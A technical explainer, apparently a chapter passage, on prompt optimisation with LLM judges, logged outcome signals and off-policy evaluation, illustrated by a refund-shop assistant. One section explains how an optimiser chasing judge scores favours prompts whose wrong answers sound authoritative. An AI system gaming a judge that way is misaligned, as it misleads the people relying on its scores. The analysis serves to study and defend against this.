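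In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025) had judges choose among the same 50 prompts for answering search questions, once by scoring from 1 to 5 and once by pairwise comparison. Comparison picked the prompt with the higher final score in seven of eight combinations of judge and task. However, judges tend to favour a reply because of its position, so most methods randomise the order of the two replies.

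### Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization

SPO, the method of Xiang and colleagues, is the simplest of the comparison methods. It starts with one prompt and three questions without answers.

1. The current prompt answers the three questions.
2. An optimiser model reads the prompt and its answers and writes a revised prompt.
3. The revised prompt answers the same three questions.
4. A judge compares the two sets of answers with the task's requirements, four times in random order.
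5. The winning prompt goes into the next round, and the loser is gone for good.

One round takes eight model calls, and the main experiments ran ten rounds. Optimisation cost about 15 cents per task, compared with $2.71 to $13.14 for methods that used known answers.

On five benchmarks, SPO's prompts averaged 66.9. OPRO, which had access to the correct answers, averaged 66.6, the best standard prompting technique averaged 65.0, and asking the question directly averaged 61.6. The 0.3-point lead over OPRO is too small to be meaningful, but matching OPRO without labels is a real achievement if it holds up elsewhere. The result also depended on the judge. On one task, Claude 3 Haiku, a weak model, scored 68.2 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge and 82.0 with Llama 3 70B.

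Evidence on open-ended writing is weaker because the two models used as judges may well have similar stylistic biases. GPT-4o-mini judged the drafts during optimisation, and GPT-4o, a larger model from the same company, then judged whether the final texts were better.

Xiang and colleagues accept that random ordering does not remove all of a judge's biases, but argue that the remaining biases do not affect the overall trend, because the verdict is only a reference for the next round. This is hard to reconcile with the procedure, in which the judge decides which prompt survives. A bias that favours the same style every time will steer the whole search.

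### The Prompt Duel Optimizer

SPO discards a prompt after it loses one round on three questions, which is risky if the judge often makes mistakes. PDO, by Wu and colleagues, keeps a pool of prompts and records the result of every comparison between them. It treats the search as a *dueling bandit* problem, where the goal is to find the best of many options and each trial reveals only which of two options won. The best prompt is the one that beats the largest number of others more than half the time.

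The main difficulty is deciding which two prompts to compare next. Twenty prompts make 190 possible pairs, and comparing each pair 25 times would take 4,750 judge calls. PDO used 750, in 30 rounds of 25, and chose each pair as follows.

1. For each prompt, PDO counts the opponents that it might still beat more than half the time, allowing for a margin of error. It keeps the prompts with the highest count.
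2. For each of these prompts, it draws a random win rate against every opponent from the range that past results make plausible. (Technically, this is a Beta distribution with parameters wins + 1 and losses + 1.) The prompt that beats the most opponents in this draw enters the duel.
3. PDO then rules out every opponent that this prompt has clearly beaten already. It draws new random win rates for the rest and picks the one with the best chance of winning.
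4. The judge compares the two prompts on a batch of cases, and PDO updates the record.

The random draws give prompts with few results a chance to be tested, and the margin of error stops PDO from using judge calls on pairs where the better prompt is already clear. Suppose refund prompt A has won 19 of its 25 duels with prompt B, a rate of 0.76. In round 30 the margin is √(1.2 × ln 30/25), or about 0.40, so A's true rate could be as low as 0.36 and B remains a possible opponent. With 76 wins in 100 duels, the margin is 0.20. A's rate is then at least 0.56, so PDO stops considering B as an opponent for A. In rounds 10 and 20, PDO also replaces the ten weakest prompts with variations on the three strongest.

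Wu and colleagues tested PDO on 16 multiple-choice reasoning tasks, with Llama 3.3 70B writing the prompts, doing the tasks and judging. Without labels, PDO scored higher than SPO, two standard techniques and no special prompt on 13 tasks. On Web of Lies, a puzzle about who is telling the truth, it scored 94.2%, and the next best method scored 86.1%. PDO scored lower than no special prompt on two tasks. SPO did so on at least seven, mostly by small amounts, which suggests that SPO's good results do not carry over to every model and task.

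The search-question tests were partly circular, because the same Llama model guided the optimisation and gave the final scores. Wu and colleagues therefore had four other models rescore a sample of the answers. PDO still scored higher than SPO with all four, by 0.09 to 0.20 on a five-point scale. The researchers also showed ten volunteers 20 pairs of answers to which Llama had given different scores, and on average 87% of the volunteers preferred the answer that Llama had scored higher.

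### PrefPO

*PrefPO* draws two prompts from a pool at random and shows a judge their outputs but not the prompts, so that a prompt's wording doesn't influence the verdict. The judge picks a winner and explains what was wrong with the loser. An optimiser then rewrites the losing prompt to address the criticism and adds the new version to the pool. After 15 rounds, *PrefPO* selects the best prompt.

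On nine reasoning tasks, with GPT-4o as the task model and GPT-5 as the judge and prompt rewriter, PrefPO averaged 87.5% when the judge could see the correct answers and 83.9% when it could not. MIPRO averaged 87.3%, GEPA 87.0% and TextGrad 85.0%, all with labels. The 83.9% still depended on labels, because PrefPO searched without them but chose the final prompt by its accuracy on labelled validation cases. A team with no labels at all should expect lower accuracy.

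PrefPO also ran on 148 writing tasks with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. With the original prompts, GPT-4o met all the requirements in 39.9% of tasks. With PrefPO's prompts, it passed 20 times out of 20 on 82.4% of tasks, close to TextGrad's 84.5%. The tasks need no reference answers, but PrefPO again chose the final prompt by how often its outputs passed the checks.

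In a separate test on the same tasks, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in one role at a time. Using GPT-5 as the optimiser, which rewrites the prompts, raised the result by 11.5 points, and using it as the judge raised the result by 6.1. A team with similar tasks and a limited budget might do better to spend it on a stronger optimiser.

### What the missing labels cost

If checking work is easier than producing it, a judge should recognise good work even on tasks that models find hard. Results from tests of this prediction vary widely.

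| Task and method | How often the judge chose correctly | Accuracy without labels | Accuracy with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disambiguation, PrefPO | 42% to 54% | 67.7% | 81.8% |
| Geometric shapes, PDO | 59% | 59.8% | 71.2% |
| Web of Lies, PDO | 85% | 94.2% | 97.9% |
| Tracking seven objects, PDO | 89% | 64.1% | 66.2% |

For PDO, the judge figure is how often the judge picked the right answer when two prompts gave different answers. For PrefPO, it is how often the judge picked the better prompt, counting ties as correct. PrefPO's judge used the labels throughout the search, while PDO used them only to choose the final prompt.

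On Disambiguation, which asks what a pronoun refers to, PrefPO's judge did no better than chance without labels. The average rewrite made the prompt 3 to 5 points worse, and showing the judge more examples didn't help. With 50 labelled examples, the judge picked the better prompt 90% of the time. *PrefPO* suggests that the judge could not infer which answers were right, and GPT-5 scored only 72% when it did the task itself. Checking an answer was no easier than producing one here, because the judge had to solve the same problem.

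On the writing tasks with checkable requirements, the judge was right 82% of the time without labels, and rewrites added nearly 14 points on average. A requirement such as using no commas is easy to check in a finished text, even when it is hard to meet.

A stronger judge can close some of the gap. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet replaced Llama on the geometric shapes task, the judge's accuracy rose from 59% to 87%, and PDO found better prompts. However, a small gap does not always mean that the judge is good. On its own version of Disambiguation, PDO scored 73.8% without labels and 74.0% with them, possibly because none of its candidate prompts was much better than the rest, so using labels could barely improve the choice.

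For the refund shop, the judge's advantage depends on what it can read. If it has the full terms, it can notice that a coat with a broken zip is still covered after 41 days, even though the assistant's prompt has no such rule. If it has only the three sentences in that prompt, it will approve the refusal. No judge can tell from the conversation whether the customer forced the zip.

### When people make the comparisons

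A person can do the judging instead of a model. Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback, a method by Lin and colleagues, starts with a pool of prompts and asks people to choose between them. According to *PrefPO*, the method uses a strategy based on dueling bandits to decide which pairs to show, as PDO does. In the shop, a member of staff would see two replies to the same request and pick the better one, without having to score them or write an ideal reply.

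Wu and colleagues consider this impractical on a large scale. At a minute each, the 750 comparisons that PDO used would take twelve and a half hours. The shop's experienced employee could label 150 refund requests in that time, and she could then use the labels to test any later prompt, whereas a comparison is informative only about the two prompts involved. Comparisons by people make more sense for the emails, which have no single right answer. It also matters who compares, because a customer may prefer an undeserved payment to a correct refusal, however well the refusal is worded.

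### How a judge can reverse a ranking

A judge can fail a right answer or pass a wrong one, and its ranking can go wrong when the rates of these errors differ between prompts. Suppose a judge passes 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and prompt A handles 70% of refund requests correctly. Its score is

0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 72.5%

Prompt B is right on only 62% of requests. With the same error rates it would score 66.5%, so the true gap of 8 points would shrink to 6 but A would still win. Now suppose that B's replies quote the shop's terms at length and sound authoritative, and that the judge therefore passes 50% of its wrong answers. B's score becomes

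0.62 × 0.95 + 0.38 × 0.50 = 77.9%

and the worse prompt wins by more than 5 points. B takes the lead as soon as the judge passes more than about 36% of its wrong answers. An optimiser that searches for high scores will tend to find prompts like B, since making wrong answers more convincing raises the score just as making more answers right does.

Comparing replies directly does not remove the problem. Suppose that, out of 100 requests, prompts A and B are both right on 50, only A is right on 20, only B is right on 12, and both are wrong on 18. On the 32 requests where only one prompt is right, a judge that always spots the right action will choose A 20 times and B 12 times. On the other 68, it has to go by wording or reasoning. If it picks B's reply on 40 of those, B wins by 52 to 48, even though A is right on 70 requests and B on 62.

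When two prompts give the same answer, PDO's judge compares their reasoning. Wu and colleagues found these verdicts less reliable than verdicts on differing answers. In a follow-up test on six tasks, they gave the winner of each reasoning comparison 0.7 of a point and the loser 0.3, instead of giving the winner the whole point, and the search generally found better prompts.

Comparing two replies cancels a judge's general leniency or harshness, which affects both equally, but not a preference for one prompt's style. Comparisons also don't measure how good the winner is, so a prompt could win every one and still mishandle a third of the refunds.

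## Outcomes recorded for each decision

An outcome signal is a recorded fact about what followed one decision. For example, a technician might examine a coat to find out whether the customer forced the zip, which nobody can tell from the conversation. Her finding becomes an outcome signal if the shop stores it with the case. Outcomes add information that neither the assistant nor a judge had, so they can expose mistakes on which all the models agree.

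### Outcomes, labels and opinions

Suppose the assistant refuses to refund the coat, and the customer reopens the case five days later. The shop now knows that she objected, but without a label it doesn't know whether it should have paid. She might have objected even if the refusal was correct, and another customer with a valid claim might have given up.

The assistant can pay, refuse or pass the case to staff, but the shop sees only the outcome of the option the assistant chose. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models*, call this the central difficulty in adapting an assistant to its user, because even frequent feedback can provide almost no information about the alternatives. The reopening of a refused case is direct evidence only about prompts that would also refuse it, whereas a label can be used to score any later prompt.

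A business figure such as the weekly refund bill also records what happened, but it covers thousands of decisions, and nobody can trace it to any one of them. A judge's verdict concerns a single decision, and the shop can request one even for an action the assistant never took. An outcome depends on people and events outside the conversation, so it takes longer to arrive and is often harder to interpret than a verdict.

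### What to write down

An optimiser can use an outcome only if the shop can connect it to the decision that came before it. A *decision record* is the log entry that makes this connection. The table shows one for the coat.

| Field | Entry | What the shop cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Case number | 4117 | Match a later event to this decision |
| Situation | Coat, delivered 41 days ago, customer reports a broken zip | Compare prompts on similar requests, or find the kinds of request that go wrong |
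| Prompt version | 12 | Credit or blame a particular prompt |
| Action | Refused | Know which decision the customer reacted to |
| Probability of that action | 0.9 | Estimate reliably how an untried prompt would have done |
| Outcome | Reopened after 5 days | Score the decision at all |

The probability that the system would choose the action it did, called the *propensity*, is the field most easily left out of logs. Here the assistant refuses requests like this one nine times in ten. The shop has to save this number when the decision is made, because it may not be able to reproduce the number after the model changes. If the model's interface does not report probabilities, the shop can estimate them by running a request several times. Where either action would be acceptable, it can also choose between them at random with known odds.

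The situation field should contain only information that was available to the assistant when it made the decision. If the shop adds the technician's finding to the customer's description, an optimiser may write a prompt that relies on information no assistant will have in time. The finding belongs in the outcome field, which stays empty until the finding arrives. *From Memory to Skills* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes MSCE, a system that follows this order as it learns procedures from its own past work. MSCE stores each step with its context, action and result, and leaves the step's value blank until feedback on the whole task arrives. To save space and reduce the privacy risk, it shortens long texts and caps the size of stored tool results. Every procedure it learns keeps a link to the steps that support it, so a person can trace a bad procedure to its origin.

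### Six kinds of outcome

Software gives the fastest feedback. When the assistant decides to pay, it sends a command to the payment system, which either runs the command or returns an error. An error shows that something went wrong, but a payment to the wrong customer goes through without an error.

Checks later in the process take longer and examine more. The workshop's inspection is one example, and *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) mentions another, a compliance check on an AI system's output.

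An employee who reviews the assistant's draft emails can send a draft unchanged, edit it, or use the old standard letter instead. An edit is more informative than acceptance or rejection because the final text shows what she wanted.

A supervisor can also override a decision, for example by paying a customer whom the assistant refused. An override is close to a label because it provides a better action. The absence of an override is much weaker evidence, because the supervisor may never have opened the case.

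The shop can record at no cost whether the case was reopened after each decision. However, reopening depends both on whether the decision was wrong and on whether the customer was persistent enough to complain.

The last kind is a forecast that resolves. Suppose the assistant also predicts how likely the workshop is to find a manufacturing fault. The usual score for such a prediction, the Brier score, is

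(p − o)²

where p is the predicted probability and o is 1 if the workshop finds a fault and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A prediction of 0.8 scores 0.04 if there is a fault and 0.64 if there is none. If the true probability is q, the average score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p equals q, so the assistant does best by reporting the true probability.

Of the six kinds of outcome, only a resolved forecast can also score other prompts. The assistant's prediction does not change what the technician finds, so her finding is a label for any prompt's prediction about the same coat. This works only if the coat reaches the workshop whatever the assistant decides. If customers send in a coat only after the shop agrees to consider a refund, forecasts about refused coats never resolve.

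The table compares the six for the refund shop.

| Outcome | Delay | Coverage | Cost | Closeness to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment command runs or fails | Seconds | Every payment | Almost none | Low: wrong payments also run |
| Workshop inspection | Three weeks | Goods that customers send in | Technician's time | High on whether the goods were faulty |
| Employee sends, edits or drops a draft | Minutes | Drafts that someone reviews | Low if she reviews them anyway | Medium: a busy employee may send a poor draft |
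| Supervisor overrides a decision | Hours or days | Cases a supervisor reads | Supervisor's time | High where she has read the case carefully |
| Customer reopens the case | Up to 30 days | Every closed case | Almost none | Low to medium: customers also dispute correct refusals |
| Forecast resolves | Until the event | Forecasts whose event someone records | Low if the shop records it anyway | High for the forecast, less for the decision based on it |

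Errors and reopened cases are easy to collect and cover many decisions, but they are the least direct evidence of whether the shop should have paid. A shop might therefore use them to find problems, and save the technician's and supervisor's time for deciding what the right action was.

### Why a weekly average teaches less

Suppose the shop installs the corrected prompt on a Monday and tracks the share of cases that customers reopen. A bad batch of zips happens to arrive that week, so requests about faulty goods triple.

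| | Ordinary requests reopened | Faulty-goods requests reopened | All requests reopened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt, first week | 45 of 900 (5%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 105 of 1,000 (10.5%) |
| New prompt, second week | 35 of 700 (5%) | 75 of 300 (25%) | 110 of 1,000 (11.0%) |

A manager with only the weekly average would see a slight rise in reopened cases and might remove the new prompt. The individual records show that the prompt cut reopened cases about faulty goods by more than half and made no difference to the rest. With the first week's mix of requests, the new prompt would have led to 70 reopened cases in 1,000.

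This correction works only because the shop recorded the situation. *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in systems that learn to predict which prompt will do best on a query. It argues that these predictors usually learn from correlations and can't separate a prompt's effect from the difficulty of the queries it received, so a prompt that handled easy requests looks good. Splitting the records by type of request removes the differences that the shop wrote down, but others may remain, such as a new courier in the second week. Randomly assigning each request to one of the two prompts during the same week would deal with those as well.

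Individual records also help with diagnosis. If the shop reads the 60 faulty-goods cases that customers reopened in the first week, it will find many refusals that cite the 30-day limit, and the missing rule will be obvious in a way that it isn't from an average of 10.5%. Some optimisers diagnose problems directly from stored records. *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026) describes the usual search as sampling new runs and testing each edit with more of them. Its own method, CASD, instead infers an edit from statistics over a fixed collection of past runs. A pattern that appears in 60 cases is also less likely to be an accident than one in the three or four failures that many optimisers show a model at a time.

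### One outcome for several choices

Even an outcome tied to one case may follow several choices. Suppose the assistant looked up the customer's earlier orders, asked her about the zip and replied in two curt sentences, and she then reopened the case. Any of these choices, or the refusal itself, might have annoyed her.

FABLE, a method from Jin and colleagues, splits each decision into how an assistant uses its memory, how it gathers information and how it responds. It receives one score for the whole combination. With three options for memory, four for gathering information and three for responding, there are 36 combinations but only 10 separate options. FABLE estimates an effect for each option, with further terms for pairs of options and for the context, so evidence that a user dislikes unnecessary questions carries over to other combinations that include them. In simulated customer-service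 tasks, FABLE raised a personalised reward by 0.077 and the match with users' preferred reply length by 0.281. It did not clearly raise the share of tasks completed, so it seems to have learned more about users' preferred style than about how to complete their tasks.

MSCE spreads a final result backwards over the steps of a task. The last step receives the final feedback R as its value. Each earlier step t receives

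V(t) = α(t) × R + (1 − α(t)) × γ × V(t + 1)

where γ is a discount below 1 and α(t), between 0 and 1, measures how informative the model's own comment on that step was. Suppose the assistant looks up the delivery date, then reads the customer's description, then pays, and the final feedback is 1. Let γ be 0.9. If reading the description has an α of 0.8, its value is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.98. If looking up the date has an α of 0.1, its value is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.98 ≈ 0.89. The system therefore treats reading the description as somewhat better evidence of how to handle such cases.

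The outcome sets the overall level of these values, but a language model sets α, so errors in the model's assessment of its own work affect how credit is shared. Tang and colleagues note that such comments are available at most steps but can be wrong, whereas final feedback is more reliable but late and rare. In their main test, MSCE had the best or joint best success rate in all five areas. On software engineering tasks it succeeded 53.9% of the time, compared with 38.5% for the same kind of agent without it. The test compared whole systems, so it does not show how much of the gain came from this way of sharing credit.

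### How much a bare verdict can teach

An outcome is often a single bit recording whether the decision worked. Tablan and colleagues measured how much a model can improve from that signal alone. They used a simulated bank with 97 customer-service tasks and about 700 policy documents, which the model had to search for the relevant rules. The model attempted every task four times, and its weights did not change. After each conversation, it could write one rule of the form "when this happens, do that" into a store of notes, which it could search in later conversations.

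The experiment had three conditions. In the first, the model kept no notes. In the second, it learned after each conversation whether it had succeeded. If it had failed, it could only write down what to avoid, since it did not know what would have worked. In the third, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. The open model Mistral Large succeeded in about 25 of 388 conversations in the first condition, 40 in the second and 66 in the third.

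The model started at a similar level in all three conditions, solving 5 to 9 of the 97 tasks on the first attempt. By the fourth attempt, it solved 14 with verdicts and 23 with corrections. The difference was clearest on the 84 tasks that the model never solved without notes. Corrections led to at least one success on 22 of them, and verdicts on only 5. Verdicts mainly helped the model repeat solutions it had found by itself. After solving a task with verdicts, it solved the task again on the next attempt 88% of the time, compared with 65% with corrections.

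A bare verdict gives more information when there are fewer alternatives. If the refund assistant could only pay or refuse, a reliable verdict of "wrong" would reveal the right answer. In the bank, a failure rules out only one of a great many possible sequences of actions.

Corrections also helped a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, whose success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7%. Each model could use the other's notes too. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of conversations with Claude's notes, compared with 17.0% with its own.

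These results show what accurate feedback can do on repeated tasks. The verdicts came from comparing the bank's database with a known correct state, so they were never wrong or late, whereas a customer's complaint can be either. Each condition ran only once, every task appeared four times, and the experiment did not test new types of task. The researchers work for the company that makes the notes system.

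### When the written rules are wrong

In *PolicyBank*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026) study failures like the refund prompt's missing rule, where the assistant follows instructions that are wrong. They looked for customer-service tasks where the written policy conflicted with the behaviour the test required. In one, the policy allowed a customer to exchange an item only for a different version of the same product, but the correct response to a broken chair was to replace it with an identical one.

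PolicyBank keeps a set of notes on when the assistant may use each of its tools. After every task, a second model reads the conversation and the feedback, then adds a note, revises one or leaves the notes unchanged. Choi and colleagues followed each flawed task with up to three variations, such as the same problem with a different customer. They tested four levels of feedback on the 21 variations in the airline tasks.

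| Feedback on each task | Success rate | Success on all four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no notes | 1% | 0% |
| Pass or fail | 31% | 0% |
| Pass or fail, with an explanation of what the assistant should have done | 74% | 48% |
| The corrected policy, written by a person | 90% | 87% |

Pass or fail alone showed that something in the policy was wrong but not which clause, so the system sometimes picked the right one, but never consistently. Results on the original airline tasks fell slightly, from 66% to 65%, and the rate of success on all four attempts fell from 58% to 52%. An explanation such as "compensation should have been offered" indicated which clause was wrong.

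One correction can also produce a rule that is too broad. The airline's written policy let insured passengers cancel for a refund only for health or weather reasons. After feedback on one task, PolicyBank correctly extended this to other reasons, but the new note also let a passenger cancel simply because he wanted to. Feedback on that later case led it to distinguish unforeseen reasons from voluntary ones. The refund shop had the same problem when its rule on faulty goods led it to refund a customer who disliked the colour of her coat. Finding the boundary of a rule requires outcomes from cases on both sides of it.

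Two other note-keeping methods in the comparison, Synapse and Agent Workflow Memory, learn only from successful runs, so they can't detect when a rule they are following correctly is a bad one. With the same model on the airline variations, they succeeded 2% and 1% of the time, respectively.

PolicyBank got its feedback from simulated testers who knew the true requirements, before any customer was involved. The 74% therefore shows the value of comments from a knowledgeable person more than the value of ordinary outcomes. A shop could get similar feedback by asking each supervisor who overrides a decision to write one line explaining why.

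### Learning with and without labels

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct test, in which the same system adapts with right answers and then without them. The system, ACE, builds a long prompt from short notes. One model call attempts a task, another draws lessons from what happened, and a third turns the lessons into additions to the prompt. ACE stores each note with counts of how often it helped or did harm.

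The tests covered AppWorld, in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email, and two sets of financial tasks, Formula and FiNER. Formula consists of calculations, and in FiNER the model attaches one of 139 tags to items in company reports. In the table, "in advance" means that ACE learned from separate training tasks, and "during use" means that it worked through the test tasks in order and updated its notes after each one.

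| Task | When ACE learned | Score without ACE | ACE without labels | ACE with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | In advance | 42.4 | 57.2 | 59.4 |
| Formula | In advance | 67.5 | 83.0 | 85.5 |
| FiNER | In advance | 70.7 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| Formula | During use | 67.5 | 78.5 | 76.5 |
| FiNER | During use | 70.7 | 67.3 | 76.7 |

On AppWorld, ACE kept about seven-eighths of its gain without labels. It could still learn from running code, since a failed command returns an error. On FiNER without labels, it gained almost nothing when it learned in advance, and it did worse than the model with no notes when it learned during use. A wrong tag produces no error message, so the system had little feedback beyond its own assessment of its answers. It is less clear why results on Formula held up so much better, though a model can often find a mistake in a calculation by redoing it.

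Zhang and colleagues conclude that without correct answers or reliable signals from execution, misleading lessons can make the prompt worse. The danger is greater during use, because a false lesson from one case affects all the cases after it. They also report that when lessons were deliberately corrupted, ACE tolerated some bad ones and fell below the starting model only when every update was harmful. On FiNER, however, an ordinary lack of good feedback was enough to do damage.

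In *Smarter by the Moment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed feedback in a similar way. Their system, DRPG, receives feedback after each answer on whether it was right. For every new question, it looks up similar earlier ones, and a second model writes a few guidelines based on which of those answers were right. With Llama 3.3 70B, scores fell on all six benchmarks when the guidelines were written without this feedback. The loss was only 0.1 points on HotpotQA, but 6.9 on the hardest set of database questions, 11.4 on Python programming and 12.8 on medical diagnosis.

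The two largest losses, on programming and diagnosis, need careful interpretation because a simpler method did better than DRPG on both tasks, even with feedback. That method showed the model earlier correct answers as examples and wrote no guidelines. Guidelines for diagnosis, such as when to suspect a severe allergic reaction, were often too narrow to apply to many later patients. Guidelines were most useful for database queries, where the same mistakes recur in different questions. A refund assistant may therefore learn a general rule about faulty goods from an outcome signal more easily than the many small product facts that decide individual cases.

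Chang and colleagues warn that clean right-or-wrong feedback at every step is an idealisation. A database query that runs without error may still answer the wrong question, and confirming that it is correct usually requires a user's approval or a later check. They expect real feedback to cover only some interactions, and they do not claim that their conclusions hold when feedback is noisy, late or incomplete.

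### Systems trained on their users' reactions

Companies with many users already train models on outcomes, although the published examples change the weights rather than the prompt. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trains it on which suggestions people accept and reject. Cursor releases new versions frequently throughout the day and collects reactions to each, so the training data come from recent versions of the model.

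Cursor reports that one such version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes and programmers worked as much as before, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model had mostly learned to withhold suggestions that programmers would have rejected. Fewer unwanted suggestions help programmers as they type, but the figures are the company's own and do not show whether the accepted code was any better.

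Designers have to decide what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system built on Continue, a coding assistant. The software records an acceptance if the user presses Tab, and a rejection if she does anything else or does nothing for ten seconds. A programmer who reads a long suggestion for eleven seconds before accepting it is therefore recorded as having rejected it. Training on this signal could favour suggestions that people can read quickly.

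Meta used outcomes less directly. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by current and former Meta employees, describes AdLlama, a model that writes advertisements. The team trained a reward model on the click performance of past ads to score new text, then trained AdLlama to write text that scored well. The reward model can score an ad that nobody has seen, so training does not have to wait for clicks. However, AdLlama learns from predicted clicks, so any errors in the predictions are built into the score it is trained to maximise. The team also measured real reactions through A/B tests, which show different users the output of different models.

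Training on resolved forecasts would avoid one limit of both systems. Cursor gets feedback only on the suggestion a programmer saw, not on others the model might have shown. A forecasting model can write ten different predictions for the same question, and all ten can be graded with the Brier score once the outcome is known. The questions must concern events after the model's training data ends, since otherwise the model might have seen the answer in training. In the shop, every coat the technician examines could supply such a question, provided the assistant makes its prediction before she opens the parcel.

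## Estimating an untried prompt from past decisions

An optimiser can use a technician's finding to score any prompt's forecast, but the log shows a customer's reaction only to the decision she received. *Off-policy evaluation* uses statistical methods to estimate how one policy would have performed from records of decisions made under another. If the estimates are reliable, an optimiser could test new prompts on last month's log without trying them on customers.

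### Why raw averages can pick the worse prompt

Suppose the shop has two prompts, A and B, and a routing program that picks one of them for each request. In one month, 500 easy requests and 500 hard ones arrive. The program sends 80% of the easy requests and 20% of the hard ones to B, and the rest to A. A request counts as a success if the customer does not reopen the case within 30 days.

| | Successes with prompt A | Successes with prompt B |
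|---|---|---|
| Easy requests | 90 of 100 (90%) | 340 of 400 (85%) |
| Hard requests | 200 of 400 (50%) | 45 of 100 (45%) |
| All requests | 290 of 500 (58%) | 385 of 500 (77%) |

Prompt A scores 5 points higher than prompt B on both easy and hard requests, but B's overall average is 19 points higher because B received most of the easy ones. An optimiser that compared the averages would keep B, the worse prompt.

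The shop can correct this by giving more weight to outcomes that were unlikely to enter the log. The program picked A for only one easy request in five, so each easy request that A handled has to stand in for five. Its weight is 1/0.2 = 5, or one over the propensity. A hard request that A handled has a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25. The estimates are then

A: (90 × 5 + 200 × 1.25)/1,000 = 70%

B: (340 × 1.25 + 45 × 5)/1,000 = 65%

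which are the success rates that each prompt would have had on all 1,000 requests. This method is *inverse propensity weighting*, which *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016) traces to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson. Splitting the log into easy and hard requests would have given the same answer here. Weighting also works when the program's choice depends on dozens of details, provided that the shop saved the propensity with each decision.

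A new policy may also choose between the prompts at random, or use different prompts for different requests. The general formula is

Ĵ(π) = (1/n) × Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ)/π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × rᵢ

where Σ adds up the n records, xᵢ is the request, aᵢ is the prompt that handled it, and rᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The old policy π₀ chose that prompt with probability π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ), and the new one would choose it with probability π(aᵢ | xᵢ).

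With correct propensities, this estimate is right on average, but a single month's estimate can be far off. The figures above are exact only because the example gives each group its expected number of successes. If successes varied by chance, the standard error of the 5-point gap would be about 6.5 points, and the weighted estimates would put B above A in more than one month in five.

### Predicting outcomes, then correcting the predictions

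The *direct method* fits a model r̂(x, a) that predicts the outcome of using prompt a on request x. It then averages the predictions for the choices that the new policy would make:

Ĵ(π) = (1/n) × Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) × r̂(xᵢ, a)

If the model predicts 90% for A on easy requests and 50% on hard ones, the estimate for A is again 70%. If the model ignores difficulty, it predicts 58% for A and 77% for B on every request, and the estimates repeat the mistake in the raw averages. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) argues that weighting is less prone to this bias. An organisation usually knows how its own system made choices but has to guess how customers would have reacted.

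The *doubly robust* estimate starts from the direct one and uses weighting to correct it:

Ĵ(π) = direct estimate + (1/n) × Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ)/π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × (rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ))

The last bracket is the model's error on a recorded outcome. For example, one model predicts a 58% success rate for A on every request. On the 100 easy requests that A handled, it predicted 58 successes and there were 90, so it was 32 too low. On the 400 hard ones, it predicted 232 and there were 200, so it was 32 too high. The correction is (32 × 5 − 32 × 1.25)/1,000, or 12 points, which raises the estimate to 70%.

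The table shows each method's estimate when the shop makes one or both of two mistakes: using a model that ignores difficulty, and assuming that the program picked each prompt half the time.

| Method | Mistake | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting | None | 70% | 65% |
| Weighting | Wrong propensities | 58% | 77% |
| Direct | None | 70% | 65% |
| Direct | Wrong model | 58% | 77% |
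| Doubly robust | Either one | 70% | 65% |
| Doubly robust | Both | 58% | 77% |

The correction also reduces noise, because the weights multiply only the model's errors, which are small when the model is good. With the right model, the standard error of the gap between A and B falls from 6.5 points to 3.3. The shop would then need about 3,400 requests instead of 13,000 to detect the gap with the 80% reliability used earlier. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) concludes that the method "virtually always improves" on weighting alone.

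### What the log cannot supply

Suppose the program had sent only 1% of the easy requests to A. Those five requests would each have a weight of 100, so one customer who reopened her case would lower A's estimate by 10 points. *Offline Contextual Multi-armed Bandits for Mobile Health Interventions* (2020) notes that a propensity close to zero makes the weight almost infinite. Analysts often cap the weights, which reduces the noise but adds bias. With a cap of 20, the five easy requests would count as 100 instead of 500, and A's estimate would average 34%.

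If the program had never used A on an easy request, there would be no outcomes to weight for that case. The formula would give A 25%, because half of the requests would contribute zero. The direct method would produce a more plausible number, perhaps by assuming that A's lead on hard requests extends to easy ones, but the log would contain no data for testing that assumption. The doubly robust correction would not help either, because it needs recorded outcomes to compare with the predictions.

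Weighting also requires the log to contain everything that influenced both the choice of prompt and the outcome. This is easy to guarantee when a program makes the choice, but not when people do. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) studies records in which users' traits affect both which model they pick and how they judge its output. If the shop let customers choose between a quick and a detailed reply, patient customers might prefer the detailed one and also be slower to complain. The detailed prompt would then look better than it is. The paper's method therefore combines the log with a randomised experiment.

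When nobody saved the propensities, analysts have to estimate them. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) does this for a health coach that can use software tools, and warns that the estimates may bias its results. Heavy tool use gave the highest average reward and helped users with low confidence in their own abilities and high health literacy, but it harmed those with high confidence and low literacy. A shop that estimates only an overall success rate could miss similar harm to one group.

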